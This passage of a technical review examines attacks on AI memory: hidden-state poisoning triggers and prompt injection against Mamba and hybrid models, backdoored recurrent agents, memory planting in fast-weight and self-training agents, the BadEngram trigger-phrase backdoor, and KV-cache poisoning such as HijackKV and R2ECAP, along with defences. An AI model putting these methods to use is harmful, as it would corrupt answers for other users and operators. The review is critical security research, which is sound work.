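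Le Mercier and colleagues then had another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, search for triggers, using each trigger's score to propose the next. Of 95 triggers, 37 reduced Mamba-2's score to zero. All 37 were fake completions, and most also included an instruction to ignore what came before. This pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, although many of the 37 differ by only a word or two and so aren't independent confirmations.

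Format also affected the score here. After a remark about sunny weather, which has nothing to do with memory, the score was 0.083 when the remark was labeled as an answer and 0.175 when it was labeled as the user's message. Removing the line break before the answer label lowered the score from 0.083 to 0.017.

Mamba-2's accuracy fell from 55.8% to about 46–50%, which the paper accurately describes as a collapse to random guessing. But the clean accuracy was already less than two standard errors above chance, so the benchmark hardly establishes that there was a memory to erase.

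| Model | Correct with no trigger | Lowest with a standard trigger | Lowest after a targeted search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8B | 61.5% | about 53% | 51.7% (from 59.2% in that run) |
| Mamba-2, 2.7B | 55.8% | 52.9% | about 46% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano, 30B | 94.6% | 84.2% | no search |

### Hybrid models mostly keep the facts

Nemotron-3-Nano is a better subject because it can do the task. It has 23 Mamba-2 layers and 6 attention layers, and its clean score was 0.892. Six of the seven standard triggers did no harm, leaving the score between 0.900 and 1.000. The mock alert reduced it to 0.683. Accuracy fell by about ten points to 84%, a larger loss than any standard trigger caused in Mamba. The parsing error doesn't obviously explain this drop, because it would have pushed accuracy towards zero. One bad result out of seven is worth following up, but Le Mercier and colleagues left a targeted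 search on Nemotron for later work.

Jamba-1.7-Mini, which has 52 billion parameters and one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers, also resisted the plain-language triggers. The claim that it collapses on RoBench-25 is based on a different kind of trigger, found by a genetic algorithm. The algorithm randomly changes and recombines candidates and keeps the best of each generation. One run produced a 12-token trigger containing the special end-of-text token. According to the authors, this token made Mamba, Jamba and Pythia collapse.

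Pythia has no recurrent state, so its failure can't be hidden state poisoning. A model trained on many documents joined end to end learns that text before a document separator is irrelevant to what follows, and attention layers can learn this as well as recurrent ones. The paper describes the trigger as a mixed failure that is probably not specific to recurrent models. Larger transformers, including two Llama models, withstood the trigger, but Llama 3 uses a differently spelled separator, so this one was ordinary text to those two models. A fair comparison would use each model's own separator.

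There is also reason to doubt that the collapse happened. In the full list of Mamba results, the authors flag the marker's score of zero as another case of the parsing error. The faulty code left out special tokens when it converted the sequence back into text. This shortens the prompt by the length of the marker, so the cut would remove the beginning of the answer, or all of it. If the results for Pythia and Jamba came from the same code, they may have the same fault. The marker did not harm Mamba-2 or Nemotron, which scored 0.150 and 0.958, both above their clean results. Until someone repeats the Jamba test by reading the generated tokens, it shouldn't count as evidence that the attack works on large hybrids. *CLASP* (2026), a later paper by the same authors about detecting such triggers, still cites it as evidence that the attack does.

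If hybrids do hold up on this benchmark, it is probably because of their attention layers, since the KV cache still holds the first abstract whatever happens to the recurrent state. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) tested what each kind of memory contributes in Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B-Instruct. The experimenters let each model read a context, then discarded either its KV cache or its recurrent state. With only the recurrent state, the models' exact retrieval of the value for a given key fell to zero, while with only the KV cache they lost what the paper calls the response policy, meaning the language, persona and tone that the context had set.

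This affects how to read RoBench-25, which tests only the retrieval of facts. A hybrid could get a perfect score even after a trigger had wiped its recurrent state, because the cache would still hold the facts. It would have lost its manner of responding, which true/false questions about an abstract wouldn't reveal. In the office example, the assistant might still be able to quote the user's rule about invoices but be less inclined to behave as the operator had set it up to. That is a guess, since the study didn't use hostile triggers and a prohibition isn't the same as a tone of voice. To test it with the study's method, one could swap in the recurrent state from a prompt with a trigger, keep the cache from a clean prompt, and see what changes.

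### Prompt injection against Jamba

The better evidence on Jamba comes from another benchmark, Open-Prompt-Injections. The prompt contains an injected task, and an attack succeeds when the model carries out that task instead of the user's. Le Mercier and colleagues used three kinds of task (sentiment analysis, spam detection and duplicate sentence detection) and five forms of attack. The naive attack inserts only the task. Three others first add line breaks, an order to ignore earlier instructions or a fake completion, and the combined attack adds all three.

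The table gives the attack success rate at the stage of use, within a single prompt.

| Attack | Jamba-1.7-Mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 49.0% | 40.3% | 27.2% |
| Line breaks | 56.5% | 46.7% | 38.8% |
| Order to ignore | 61.2% | 49.8% | 14.2% |
| Fake completion | 71.3% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| Combined | 74.3% | 51.0% | 16.5% |

The difference between the naive and combined forms is taken as the contribution of hidden state poisoning. For Jamba, the combined form succeeds 1.516 times as often as the naive one. The ratio is 1.265 for the smaller Llama model and 0.607 for the larger one, where the combined form succeeds less often than the naive one.

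Ratios depend on the baseline success rate, however, and the comparison between models changes with the choice of attack. A fake completion alone multiplies the success rate by 1.455 for Jamba and by 1.463 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, so by this measure a pure transformer is just as vulnerable. In absolute terms, Jamba's rate rises by 22.3 points and the Llama model's by 12.6. The combined attack adds 25.3 points for Jamba and 10.7 for the smaller Llama model. Absolute changes therefore support the claim that the attacks affect Jamba more, although results vary considerably within each condition, with standard deviations of 6 to 18 points.

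It's less clear that Jamba is more vulnerable because of its recurrent state. Fake completions and orders to ignore earlier text are standard prompt injection techniques that also work on transformers. Jamba already follows the naive injection about half of the time, so it may have had weaker training against such attacks. The experiment compares one hybrid with two transformers that differ in size, training data and tuning, so it can't isolate the effect of the architecture. A more convincing comparison would use two models with the same training and different layers.

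This result is also in some tension with the one on RoBench-25, where similar plain-language triggers had little effect on Jamba's ability to retrieve facts. If the triggers make injection easier by erasing the state, they must erase something that retrieval doesn't depend on. The study of Qwen and Falcon suggests this could be the response policy, since losing it while keeping the facts would produce both results. The simpler explanation is that the triggers prompt Jamba to change tasks without erasing anything in particular. Neither benchmark can show which explanation is right.

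### Replications and related work

No independent group appears to have rerun RoBench-25. The closest thing to a replication is Bonetto's separate attack, which uses gradients to search for inputs with low transition factors and also reduces accuracy. This attack supports the idea that such inputs exist, but it doesn't test the plain-language triggers.

*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) independently compares prompt injection on Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B, which have the same size and training text. The comparison used four attacks from Garak, a tool that scans language models for vulnerabilities, and repeated each prompt 25 times. One attack, much like the injections against Jamba, hides an instruction inside a text the model is supposed to translate. It succeeded in 43% of trials on Mamba and 42% on Pythia. An attack that asks the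 model to repeat a word endlessly succeeded less often on Mamba (58% against 67%), and the success rates of the other two attacks were almost the same on both models.

Their main concern is statistical, and it also applies to the trigger searches. Prompts in such tests are often very similar, and counting them as separate trials can exaggerate the amount of evidence, by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6 in the cases they examined. For one attack, which tries to get the model to print raw terminal control codes, the uncorrected rates were 31% for Mamba and 21% for Pythia. Grouping similar prompts changed the rates to 26% and 24%, which removed most of Mamba's apparent weakness relative to Pythia.

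An earlier version of their paper compared nine models, including a hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention and Llamba-3B, a model with Mamba-2 layers distilled from a Llama transformer (trained to imitate it). Its results were less favourable to recurrent models. Transformers were generally more resistant to the hidden translation instruction, with one exception, and among models of middling mathematical ability, those with any Mamba-2 layers were the easiest to attack this way. Llamba resisted the repetition attack better than the Llama model it came from. Some Mamba-based models may well have a modest weakness to injection, but it depends on the attack and on which models are compared. None of these tests measured whether the attack had erased anything.

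Other research on the robustness of SSMs deals with different threats. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) studied a model that predicts numerical series, and found that attackers can easily construct harmful inputs without knowing the model. Adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked examples, helped only a little on San Francisco traffic data, where the error under attack fell from 0.069 to 0.065 and the error on clean data rose slightly. It helped more on river flow, where the error under attack fell from 12.1 to 10.1. This paper too is about damage more than planting, because its attacks aimed to make the forecasts as wrong as possible, and it leaves steering them towards a chosen false value for future work.

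*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (Malik et al., 2025) measured how corrupted and adversarial images affect vision SSMs. An image classifier normally starts each image with a fresh state, so these results reveal little about how long a corrupted state would last. Backdoor attacks on vision SSMs instead alter the training data so that the trained model misclassifies images containing a certain mark.

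*The Implicit Bias of Structured State Space Models Can Be Poisoned*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, proves that correctly labelled training examples can also harm simple SSMs that learn from the outputs of another SSM. Such a model usually learns a rule that also works on longer sequences than those it trained on. Adding a few special examples can make it learn a rule that fits the training data but fails on the longer sequences. The paper doesn't extend the proof to Mamba, and the attacker needs access to the training set.

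## Planting a lasting change in recurrent policies and fast weights

Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019) gave an early demonstration that a recurrent state can carry something an attacker chose. In *Design of Intentional Backdoors in Sequential Models*, they trained a small navigation agent with a single network that held two policies, or rules for choosing actions. One policy served the user and the other served the attacker, and a signal that lasted one time step switched between them.

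### A switch inside an LSTM

The agent starts at the bottom of a square grid with randomly placed holes and sees only the 3 by 3 block of cells around it. The user wants it to reach the top right corner, and the attacker wants it to reach the top left. In the demonstration, a coloured patch appeared in the agent's view at step 12 and was gone at step 13. The agent turned towards the attacker's corner and kept going until the episode ended. In the same grid without the patch, it went to the user's corner.

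The researchers trained this agent on a mix of two kinds of episode. Normal episodes rewarded only the user's goal. In the others, the patch appeared at a random step, and from then on the reward was for reaching the attacker's goal. Training favoured whichever kind the agent was currently worse at.

The network was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older recurrent design that updates each memory cell by

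$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde{c}_t$$

Here $\tilde{c}_t$ is the proposed new content, $i_t$ is the input gate and $f_t$ is the forget gate, which sets how much old content the cell keeps. Both gates lie between 0 and 1. If the patch opens the input gate, it writes a value into the cell, and the cell holds that value for as long as the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate near 0. An LSTM computes its gates from its own previous output as well as the current input, so a stored value can in principle help keep the forget gate open. A single Mamba layer computes its transition factors from the input alone, so a value stored there can't do this.

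Yang and colleagues looked for such cells by running the agent 350 times with the patch and 350 times without it. Some cells reacted briefly to the patch, some did not react, and others moved to a new level and stayed there. They saw this lasting shift only in the tampered agent. Changing those values by hand switched the agent's goal in either direction, and the agent still avoided the holes. This is good evidence that the stored numbers controlled the agent's goal, and no experiment on hidden state poisoning has produced comparable evidence.

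Ordinary testing would probably have missed the tampering. On 17 by 17 grids with 30 holes and no patch, the tampered agent and a clean one reached the user's goal in about 93% and 95% of 1,000 trials. (The paper labels both figures as the tampered agent's, but the higher one is presumably the clean agent's.) Other grids revealed more problems:

| Grid and holes | Clean agent, no patch: reaches user's goal | Tampered agent, no patch: reaches user's goal | Tampered agent, patch: reaches attacker's goal |
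|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7, 7 holes | 92.8% | 94.6% | 54.9% |
| 11 × 11, 22 holes | 85.6% | 93.9% | 70.1% |
| 19 × 19, 19 holes | 99.5% | 96.2% | 99.4% |
| 23 × 23, no holes | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 27 × 27, 27 holes | 99.8% | 79.5% | 99.6% |

The researchers suggest that the attack failed on small grids because the cells had not settled when the patch appeared. The density of holes probably matters too, since an agent that changes its destination late has a harder route when there are many holes, regardless of what is in its memory. On an empty 7 by 7 grid the agent did reach the attacker's goal, and on 11 by 11 grids its success fell from 90.6% with 11 holes to 70.1% with 22.

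The zero in the table results from an accidental trigger. On the empty 23 by 23 grid, the tampered agent walked to the attacker's corner although no patch had appeared. With no holes to move around, all 1,000 trials are the same run. The cells that stored the goal changed level between steps 23 and 30. In another grid, the stored value dropped at about step 20 and the agent abandoned the attacker's goal. Yang and colleagues conjecture that the gates don't work properly in surroundings unlike those in training. An attacker who plants a switch this way can't fully control what turns it on or off.

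### An opponent's movements as the trigger

The patch attack requires someone to alter what the agent sees. *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) removed that requirement in two-player games between simulated humanoids or four-legged "ants" by using the opponent's actions as the trigger. In most tests, the opponent triggered the backdoor by standing still for a while.

They first trained a policy to lose as quickly as possible, since they expected an LSTM's memory of the trigger to fade within hundreds of steps. They then recorded games in which a player used a good policy until it encountered the trigger and the losing policy afterwards. They trained an LSTM to imitate these recordings. The trigger reduced the LSTM's win rate by 17 to 37 percentage points across four games. In a race between humanoids, the win rate fell from 47.1% to 9.9%.

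The attack didn't always have the intended effect. In that race, the victim also lost less often, 20.8% of the time instead of 52.2%, because most games became ties. The experiments are also weaker evidence about memory than the grid-world study. A humanoid that falls over in response to the trigger may then lose because of its position, even if it remembers nothing. Wang and colleagues did not edit the LSTM's state to distinguish between these explanations.

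Retraining on 1,000 normal games only weakened the backdoor. Win rates under the trigger rose by 7 to 15 points in three types of game and fell by 5 in the fourth, and 500 further passes through the data made almost no difference. Normal games rarely contain the trigger, so retraining on them does little to remove the network's response to it.

Two defences from 2026 monitor the agent's behaviour instead. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) fits a statistical model to 20,000 recorded episodes and flags steps where the model's uncertainty about the agent's situation and action is unusually high. The model needs whole episodes, so during a game the detector completes the current one with endings taken from the recordings. Against BackdooRL, its average AUROC was 0.859, meaning it scored a random backdoored step above a random normal one 86% of the time. When the attacker tuned the losing actions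 to look normal, the agent either failed to learn the backdoor or played worse in ordinary games.

False alarms could still be a problem. In a test against a different attack on two Atari games, the detector caught 75% and 80% of the backdoored steps but flagged about 10% of the normal ones. At that rate, a normal episode of 200 steps would produce about 20 false alarms.

*BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compares the agent's action probabilities with those in clean runs. If the difference stays large for five steps in a row, the basic version replaces the agent's action half of the time with a typical one. In three BackdooRL games, this raised the agent's win rate under the trigger from 16–19% to 37–50%, about the same as without the trigger. The method corrects the actions but doesn't change the LSTM's state, so a switch stored there would stay on. It also needs new baseline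 runs when conditions change, and Yu and colleagues have not tested it against attackers who deliberately keep the difference small.

In both attacks the attacker controlled the training, and a clean agent that saw the patch still went to the user's goal. These experiments therefore show what a recurrent state can hold, but not that hostile input alone could put it there. Models that write new associations during ordinary operation are more relevant to that question.

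### Replacing one stored value with the delta rule

Fast weights provide such an operation. In the simplest case the memory is a matrix $S$ that stores values under keys, and multiplying it by a key $k$ returns the value $Sk$. To store a new value $v$ under that key, the delta rule computes the error in the current answer and corrects it:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + b\,(v - S_{t-1}k)\,k^{\top}$$

The number $b$ sets the size of the correction. Zhang, Ta and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* that this correction is one step of gradient descent on the squared error.

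Suppose the memory holds the value $(2, 1)$ under the key $k_1 = (1, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$ under $k_2 = (0, 1)$. A new input then writes $(5, -1)$ under $k_1$ with $b = 1$. The error is $(5,-1) - (2,1) = (3,-2)$, and the update is

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&3\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}3\\-2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}5&0\\-1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

The key $k_1$ now returns only the new value, $(5, -1)$, and $k_2$ still returns $(0, 3)$. A purely additive rule would have left the sum of the old and new values, $(7, 0)$, under $k_1$.

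For any other key $k'$, the answer changes by

$$b\,(k^{\top}k')\,(v - S_{t-1}k)$$

Writing to key $k$ doesn't change the value retrieved by an orthogonal key $k'$, because $k^{\top}k' = 0$. If the two keys have length 1 and a dot product of 0.6, the write changes the value retrieved by $k'$ by 60% as much as the value retrieved by $k$.

Within a component of a Mamba state, later tokens shrink a user's rule and an attacker's instruction by the same proportion. The delta rule removes that constraint. In the office example, a hostile document could in principle replace the address stored for invoices and leave the rest of the memory intact, so the assistant would otherwise seem normal. The delta rule is also widely used, and the Gated DeltaNet layers in Qwen3.5 combine it with a decay factor.

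This is harder in practice because the attacker writes text, which the model turns into keys, values and step sizes through learned projections. An attacker with the weights could search for text that produces the right key, but the text would have to do so in many layers at once. The write fully replaces the old value only if the step size is $b = 1/\lVert k \rVert^2$. At most $d$ keys of dimension $d$ can be mutually orthogonal, so a memory that stores more than $d$ facts under separate keys will have some overlapping keys. The user can also overwrite the attacker's value later by writing under the same key.

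A trained model may not follow the textbook rule. *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers* (2026) examines layers that train on their input in this way, and warns that the standard equations do not fully describe the released systems. Freezing the fast-weight updates in two of the trained models made perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, more than four times higher, so these models clearly depended on their fast weights. This doesn't show that a second write cleanly replaces the first, and the paper recommends testing that directly.

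### Surprise and forgetting in Titans

The memory module in Titans generalises the delta rule. Its full update, with $U_t$ for the accumulated change, is

$$U_t = \eta_t U_{t-1} - \theta_t \nabla \lVert M_{t-1}(k_t) - v_t \rVert^2$$

$$M_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,M_{t-1} + U_t$$

With a linear memory, no momentum ($\eta_t = 0$) and no forgetting ($\alpha_t = 0$), the Titans update is exactly the delta rule with $b = 2\theta_t$. The input influences all three coefficients, and Titans has separate controls for erasing and planting. When $\alpha_t$ is near 1, a token erases almost everything the memory held before it, as a hidden state poisoning trigger is meant to do. A token with a small $\alpha_t$ and a large gradient keeps the old content and writes a strong new association.

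Momentum could strengthen a planted association. If $\eta_t$ stayed at 0.9 and later tokens added no gradients, one surprising token would eventually move the memory ten times as far as its first step did. Later tokens in real text would add gradients, some of which might undo the change, and the model can lower $\eta_t$ when the subject changes.

Other features would make a targeted attack less precise. Behrouz and colleagues recommend a memory with at least two layers, in which different keys share weights, so a write under one key can disturb what is stored under others, even orthogonal ones. In one of their designs, the memory trains on the output of an attention layer instead of the raw input, so that layer would process a hostile passage first.

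*Decision Titan* (2026) uses a similar memory for reinforcement learning, and *NavTTT* (2026) uses one for robot-style navigation, so a poisoned memory could affect what an agent does as well as what it writes.

### Agents that train on their own experience

*Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes TMEM, a system built on small Qwen3 models that takes a more direct route from text to weights. When the conversation reaches a set length, between about 4,000 and 12,000 tokens, the agent writes question-and-answer pairs about it. The software trains an adapter (a small set of extra weights added to the frozen model) on these pairs, then clears the conversation without leaving a text summary in its place.

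The instructions for writing these pairs require each answer to have direct support in the session. This guards against invented facts but not against a hostile line in a supplier's document, because that line is part of the session. The instructions also call for preferences and plans, and an attacker would want the assistant to record the outside address as one of these. If the agent turned the line into a training pair, the address could influence later answers with no hostile text left in the visible context. Someone would have to inspect the pairs before training to find the address.

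The agent's rewriting of text into question-and-answer pairs would probably help the attacker. On a test of long conversations, the smaller model gave exactly the right answer 25.5% of the time after training on such pairs, but only 7.6% after training on the raw text. Since even the higher rate is low, the model would presumably also fail to recall an attacker's planted fact most of the time, unless the hostile document led the agent to write several pairs about it.

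In TMEM's experiments, the adapter accumulates changes within an episode and starts from zero in the next, so any poison in it could last only one episode. *RPMem* (2026) uses a second network to convert each session into adapter weights, and its memory is meant to last across sessions.

No published experiment appears to test whether hostile text can plant a chosen change in Titans, TMEM or similar models. The risk is an inference from their update rules. A simple, direct test would be to give the agent a document with a false association, clear the text, and measure how often the agent produces the attacker's answer. That rate could then be compared with the rate after a harmless document and with the same agent's rate after an adapter reset.

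### Edited memory parameters in BadEngram

*BADENGRAM* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) attacks a model's "memory" by editing its parameters rather than its running state. The attack targets models that look up learned values for short token sequences in a large table and use a gate to control how strongly each value affects the computation. The table and the gate are ordinary parameters that stay fixed while the model runs, so no prompt can write to them. The attacker edits them in a downloaded model and distributes the altered copy.

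The researchers changed 0.019% of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's parameters without changing the lookup table. With a trigger phrase in the prompt, the model complied with 47.8% of harmful requests from one benchmark and 64.0% from another. Without the phrase, it complied with 0.9% and 0%, respectively. In a much smaller model, the attack worked on 96.6% of inputs with the trigger. Restoring the clean looked-up values cut that to 0.15%, so the attack depended on the memory component.

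The backdoor lasts because it is in the model file, so clearing the model's running state would not remove it. Checking the file against a signed record of the original parameters does reveal the change. The researchers' checker accepted the clean Qwen file and rejected the altered one. This check can't protect fast weights while the model runs, because harmless text changes them too. A signature could verify only the weights the model started with.

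## Influence that stays in reused caches after the text is deleted

A KV cache can carry the influence of a hostile text into a prompt that doesn't contain it. Suppose the office assistant's prompt on Monday contains the supplier's document followed by the company's invoicing rules. The model can attend to the document while it computes the vectors for the rules, and the service caches those vectors because many later prompts will need them. On Friday the prompt contains only the rules and the user's request, but the service loads Monday's vectors, which the document may have influenced.

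### Two caches for the same passage

Earlier text influences the keys and values that the service keeps for a later passage. Attention in each layer mixes information from the earlier text into the passage's representations, and the next layer computes its keys and values from the result.

Suppose a word in the rules gives 10% of its attention weight to the supplier's document and 90% to the rules. For simplicity, suppose also that values are single numbers, averaging 5 in the document and 1 in the rules. Attention returns 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, but would have returned 1 if the model had read only the rules. The next layer computes the word's key and value from 1.4, and deleting the supplier's document afterwards does not change them.

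Zhu and colleagues call the difference between R2's conditioned cache (computed after R1) and its plain cache (computed from R2 alone) the residual:

$$\Delta_{R_2} = C^{\text{cond}}_{R_2} - C^{\text{plain}}_{R_2}$$

Moving a passage to a new position in the prompt is a separate, easier problem. Many models mark a token's position by rotating its key. The service can undo the old rotation exactly and apply the new one, but this doesn't remove the deleted text's remaining influence.

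The influence left in the cache can be large enough to matter. Zhang and colleagues put various texts in front of a passage and found that its keys changed by about 50% on average and its values by about 25%. In a separate test, random noise of 20% was enough to alter a model's output, though random noise doesn't push an answer in any particular direction.

A reused cache can also retain specific facts from deleted text, such as the family names in *KV-Repurpose*. GPT-OSS-120B produced the right name in at least one of three attempts for 35 of 100 names, and for none when the cache was built without the name. The later prompt asked for the name outright, which favoured leakage.

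### Exact-prefix and position-independent reuse

None of this affects a service that reuses a passage's cache only when all the text before the passage also matches. OpenAI's documentation states that the entire prefix has to match. The open-source serving software vLLM enforces this by splitting a prompt into blocks and including each block's lookup key in the key of the next one. Two blocks with the same text but different preceding text therefore have different keys. On Friday, such a service would find no match for the rules and would recompute their vectors.

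If the supplier's document were part of the matching prefix, it would also be in Friday's visible context, and the attack would be ordinary prompt injection. This protection depends on the lookup distinguishing different prefixes, and Zhu and colleagues mention earlier attacks that make two different prefixes share a lookup key.

With position-independent reuse, the software treats the rules on Monday and the rules on Friday as the same item, although their correct vectors differ. Engineers knew that this mismatch makes answers less accurate. Systems such as CacheBlend and EPIC reduce it by recomputing some of the passage's tokens, typically 10% to 20%, in the new prompt.

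### HijackKV

HijackKV, which Zhang and colleagues published in July 2026, uses the mismatch to make a model give a wrong answer chosen by the attacker. The attacker is an ordinary user of a service that shares its cache between users. They can't read or edit the cache or add anything to another user's prompt. They send the service a short hostile prefix followed by a passage that other users are likely to need, such as a company's FAQ, and the service caches the passage.

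The attacker finds the prefix on a private copy of the model. Let $p$ be the prefix, $\tilde{X}$ the shared passage, $X$ the victim's context that includes it, $q$ the victim's question and $\tilde{r}$ the wrong answer. The attacker looks for

$$p^* = \arg\min_p \mathcal{L}\left(\mathrm{LLM}(X \oplus q \mid T^p_{\tilde{X}}),\ \tilde{r}\right)$$

where $T^p_{\tilde{X}}$ is the passage's cache computed after $p$, the symbol $\oplus$ joins two texts, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is small when the model is likely to answer $\tilde{r}$. At each step, the search uses gradients to pick promising token substitutions, tries some of them, and keeps the best. The prefix leaves the prompt before the model answers, so the search rewards only influence that survives in the passage's vectors.

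The tests used three models with about 8 billion parameters (from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families) and 200 questions from each of four question-answering benchmarks. The poisoned passage made up 30% of the victim's context. Zhang and colleagues report an average success rate of 94%, which matches the share of answers that changed in any way, averaged over their 48 combinations of model, benchmark and reuse method. On average, 90% of answers changed to the one the attacker chose. This share was 96% with plain reuse and 88% when the system recomputed a tenth of the cached tokens. All of these rates were measured with the poisoned cache already in the victim's prompt.

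Position-independent cache reuse damages answers even without an attacker. On one benchmark it lowered Llama's accuracy from 73% to 58%, so some answers would have changed without the attack. It is much harder to explain in this way how often the model gave the attacker's chosen answer, because a random prefix of the same length never produced that answer. This makes the attack the clearest published case of planting influence in a store that users can't read.

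The attack depends heavily on the optimised prefix. In the test where the optimised prefix succeeded every time, a plain instruction to give the wrong answer worked in 17.5% of cases, and a longer passage of misinformation in 23.5%. A supplier's document written in ordinary language would probably do no better. The prefix is also specific to one question. It still worked 94% of the time when users rephrased that question, so the attacker has to predict what somebody will ask but not the exact wording.

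The effect weakens when the poisoned passage is further from the question, or when the attack is used on a model other than the one it was optimised on. When 2,048 tokens of unrelated text separated the passage from the question, the rate at which the model gave the attacker's chosen answer fell to between 46% and 48%. Prefixes optimised on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model produced the chosen answer about 37% of the time on a 70-billion-parameter one, and only about 11% of the time on a small Qwen model.

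Existing defences had little effect. RobustKV and CachePrune, which remove suspicious cache entries, still left a targeted rate of 79% after discarding half of the cache. RobustKV discards the entries that get little attention, so it tends to keep the poisoned ones, which get a lot. Methods that compress the cache similarly tend to keep influential entries, and they left the rate at 97%.

Partial recomputation helps more, but it needs to cover most of the passage. When Zhang and colleagues combined the rules that CacheBlend and EPIC use to select tokens, they found the following:

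| Share of cached tokens recomputed | Attacker's chosen answer | Cost relative to recomputing 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73.0% | 1.0 |
| 40% | 54.5% | 1.8 |
| 60% | 29.0% | 2.6 |
| 80% | 11.5% | 3.5 |

An attacker can also recover some of the lost success by including recomputation in the private search. Zhang and colleagues suggest refusing to reuse a cache when recomputation shows that it deviates too far from the correct vectors. The threshold may be hard to set, because harmless prefixes also change the keys by about half.

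The experiments also assume that the attacker's version of the passage gets into the cache. If another user's request has already cached the passage, the attacker has to wait for that entry to expire or choose a different passage. This makes popular passages, which are the most useful targets, also the hardest to poison. Zhang and colleagues expect the attack to be most practical for moderately shared material, such as internal documents, code files and instructions for agents.

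### R2ECAP

Zhu and colleagues (October 2026) aimed a second attack, R2ECAP, at systems that keep the caches of earlier answers and load them when a similar question arises. These systems discard the reasoning that led to an answer and store only the answer's text and its cache, which was conditioned on that reasoning. An attacker chats with the system until it produces misleading reasoning (R1) followed by a normal-looking answer (R2), then lets it save the answer. The attack requires neither the model's weights nor nonsense tokens.

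They tested Gemma-2-9B, GLM-4-9B and Qwen2.5-7B on three sets of tasks. GPQA has difficult four-option science questions, and the attacker aimed for a particular wrong option. MBPP and BigCodeBench are programming tasks, where the attack succeeded if the program ran and had a chosen fault, such as sorting in descending instead of ascending order. The table gives the range across the three models. The last column covers retrieval as well as use, because the system had to find the poisoned entries by similarity.

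| Tasks | Misleading R1, no constraint on R2 | R2ECAP, same question | R2ECAP, other questions in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 13–29% | 46–79% | 20–24% |
| MBPP | 0–2% | 40–71% | 37–46% |
| BigCodeBench | 0–12% | 61–77% | 16–28% |

The GPQA result for other questions is hardly evidence of an attack. A model guessing among four options would pick the target 25% of the time, and Zhu and colleagues note that the models sometimes chose it without a poisoned cache. The programming results are more convincing because a model would rarely produce those particular faults by accident.

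Even so, the test favored the attacker. The researchers built the store of saved answers in advance from pairs of R1 and R2, and it seems to have held only poisoned entries. In a real store, those entries would compete with many legitimate answers. The researchers separately tested whether an attacker could get such pairs out of a model by chatting. Their search found an acceptable pair within 20 calls in 91% of trials with two-round conversations, but in only 27% with three rounds. The paper doesn't combine the two stages in a single attack.

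R2ECAP beat HijackKV in eight of the nine combinations of model and task set, and took about 10 seconds per example, compared with 800 for HijackKV. HijackKV's success rates in this comparison ranged from 2% to 68%, far below those in its own paper. Zhu and colleagues gave it fewer search steps and harder tasks, so the comparison is better evidence of how long each attack takes than of how strong HijackKV can be.

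A prompt injection detector flagged 1% of the saved answers. It looks for hostile instructions, and the saved answers contained none. They did contain errors, which a reviewer could have found by checking the code.

### How much comes from the deleted text

R2ECAP writes the attacker's target into R2, the text that the system keeps. For the programming tasks, R2 is a complete program with the chosen fault, introduced by a sentence that refers back to earlier reasoning. A model may copy this program even without any residual influence from the deleted text.

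Zhu and colleagues separated the two influences by loading either the conditioned or the plain cache of the same R2. The conditioned cache had the higher success rate for every model and task set, with the largest gaps on the programming tasks. The text was identical, so the deleted reasoning must have caused the difference. But the deleted reasoning had little effect on its own. When R1 was misleading and R2 was unconstrained, the attack almost never worked on MBPP, and its success rates on GPQA were close to guessing. The deleted text seems mainly to make the model more likely to follow a wrong answer that is still in the cache.

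In a smaller experiment, the researchers wrote pairs of passages to be deleted (R1) that differed only in the value they named, followed by a retained passage (R2) that named neither value. They applied the difference between the two caches to Qwen2.5-7B and measured the model's preference between the two values. In 83 of 96 cases, the preference moved towards the value in the deleted passage.

The shifts were small, however, with a median of 0.34 in log-odds, which multiplies the relative odds of the two values by 1.4. If the model were otherwise undecided between them, swapping one R1 for the other would move the probability of a value from about 46% to 54%. The researchers limit the finding to relative preferences and don't claim that the model would write the attacker's value in a free answer.

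After ordinary text is deleted, a reused cache can still carry a specific preference from it, but usually a weak one. HijackKV shows that an optimised prefix can make this leftover influence strong enough to determine the model's output, even though the only text left in the prompt is harmless and contains the correct answer.

### Overwriting the cache directly

An attacker with access to the server can alter the cache directly. Ganesh, Iyer and Ananthan (2025), in *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, describe History Swapping, in which the attacker overwrites part of the cache while the model is writing. They asked Qwen3 models to explain how to make espresso, then replaced a block of recent cache entries with entries from an explanation of a star's life cycle.

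The topic changed in 64 of 324 runs, all of which overwrote every layer. The listed settings imply 108 such runs, so about 59% of the full overwrites changed the topic. In one, the model kept writing about coffee for about 800 tokens before it switched to stars. In another, it switched immediately but still ended with a table about espresso, presumably because the attack had not changed the earliest cache entries. In other runs, the output collapsed into repetition.

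Since the attacker has to read and write the cache itself, these results aren't evidence that a hostile document could do the same.

### Which services are exposed

Few deployed services appear to have everything HijackKV needs: position-independent reuse, a cache shared between users, and cached vectors computed after other people's text. Zhang and colleagues cite the major providers' caches as evidence that reuse is widespread, but those are prefix caches, which their own analysis finds safe. OpenAI states that it doesn't share prompt caches between organisations. According to *KV-Repurpose*, the widely used serving engines still focus on exact prefixes. Zhang and colleagues ran all their experiments offline, and R2ECAP's target is a research design.

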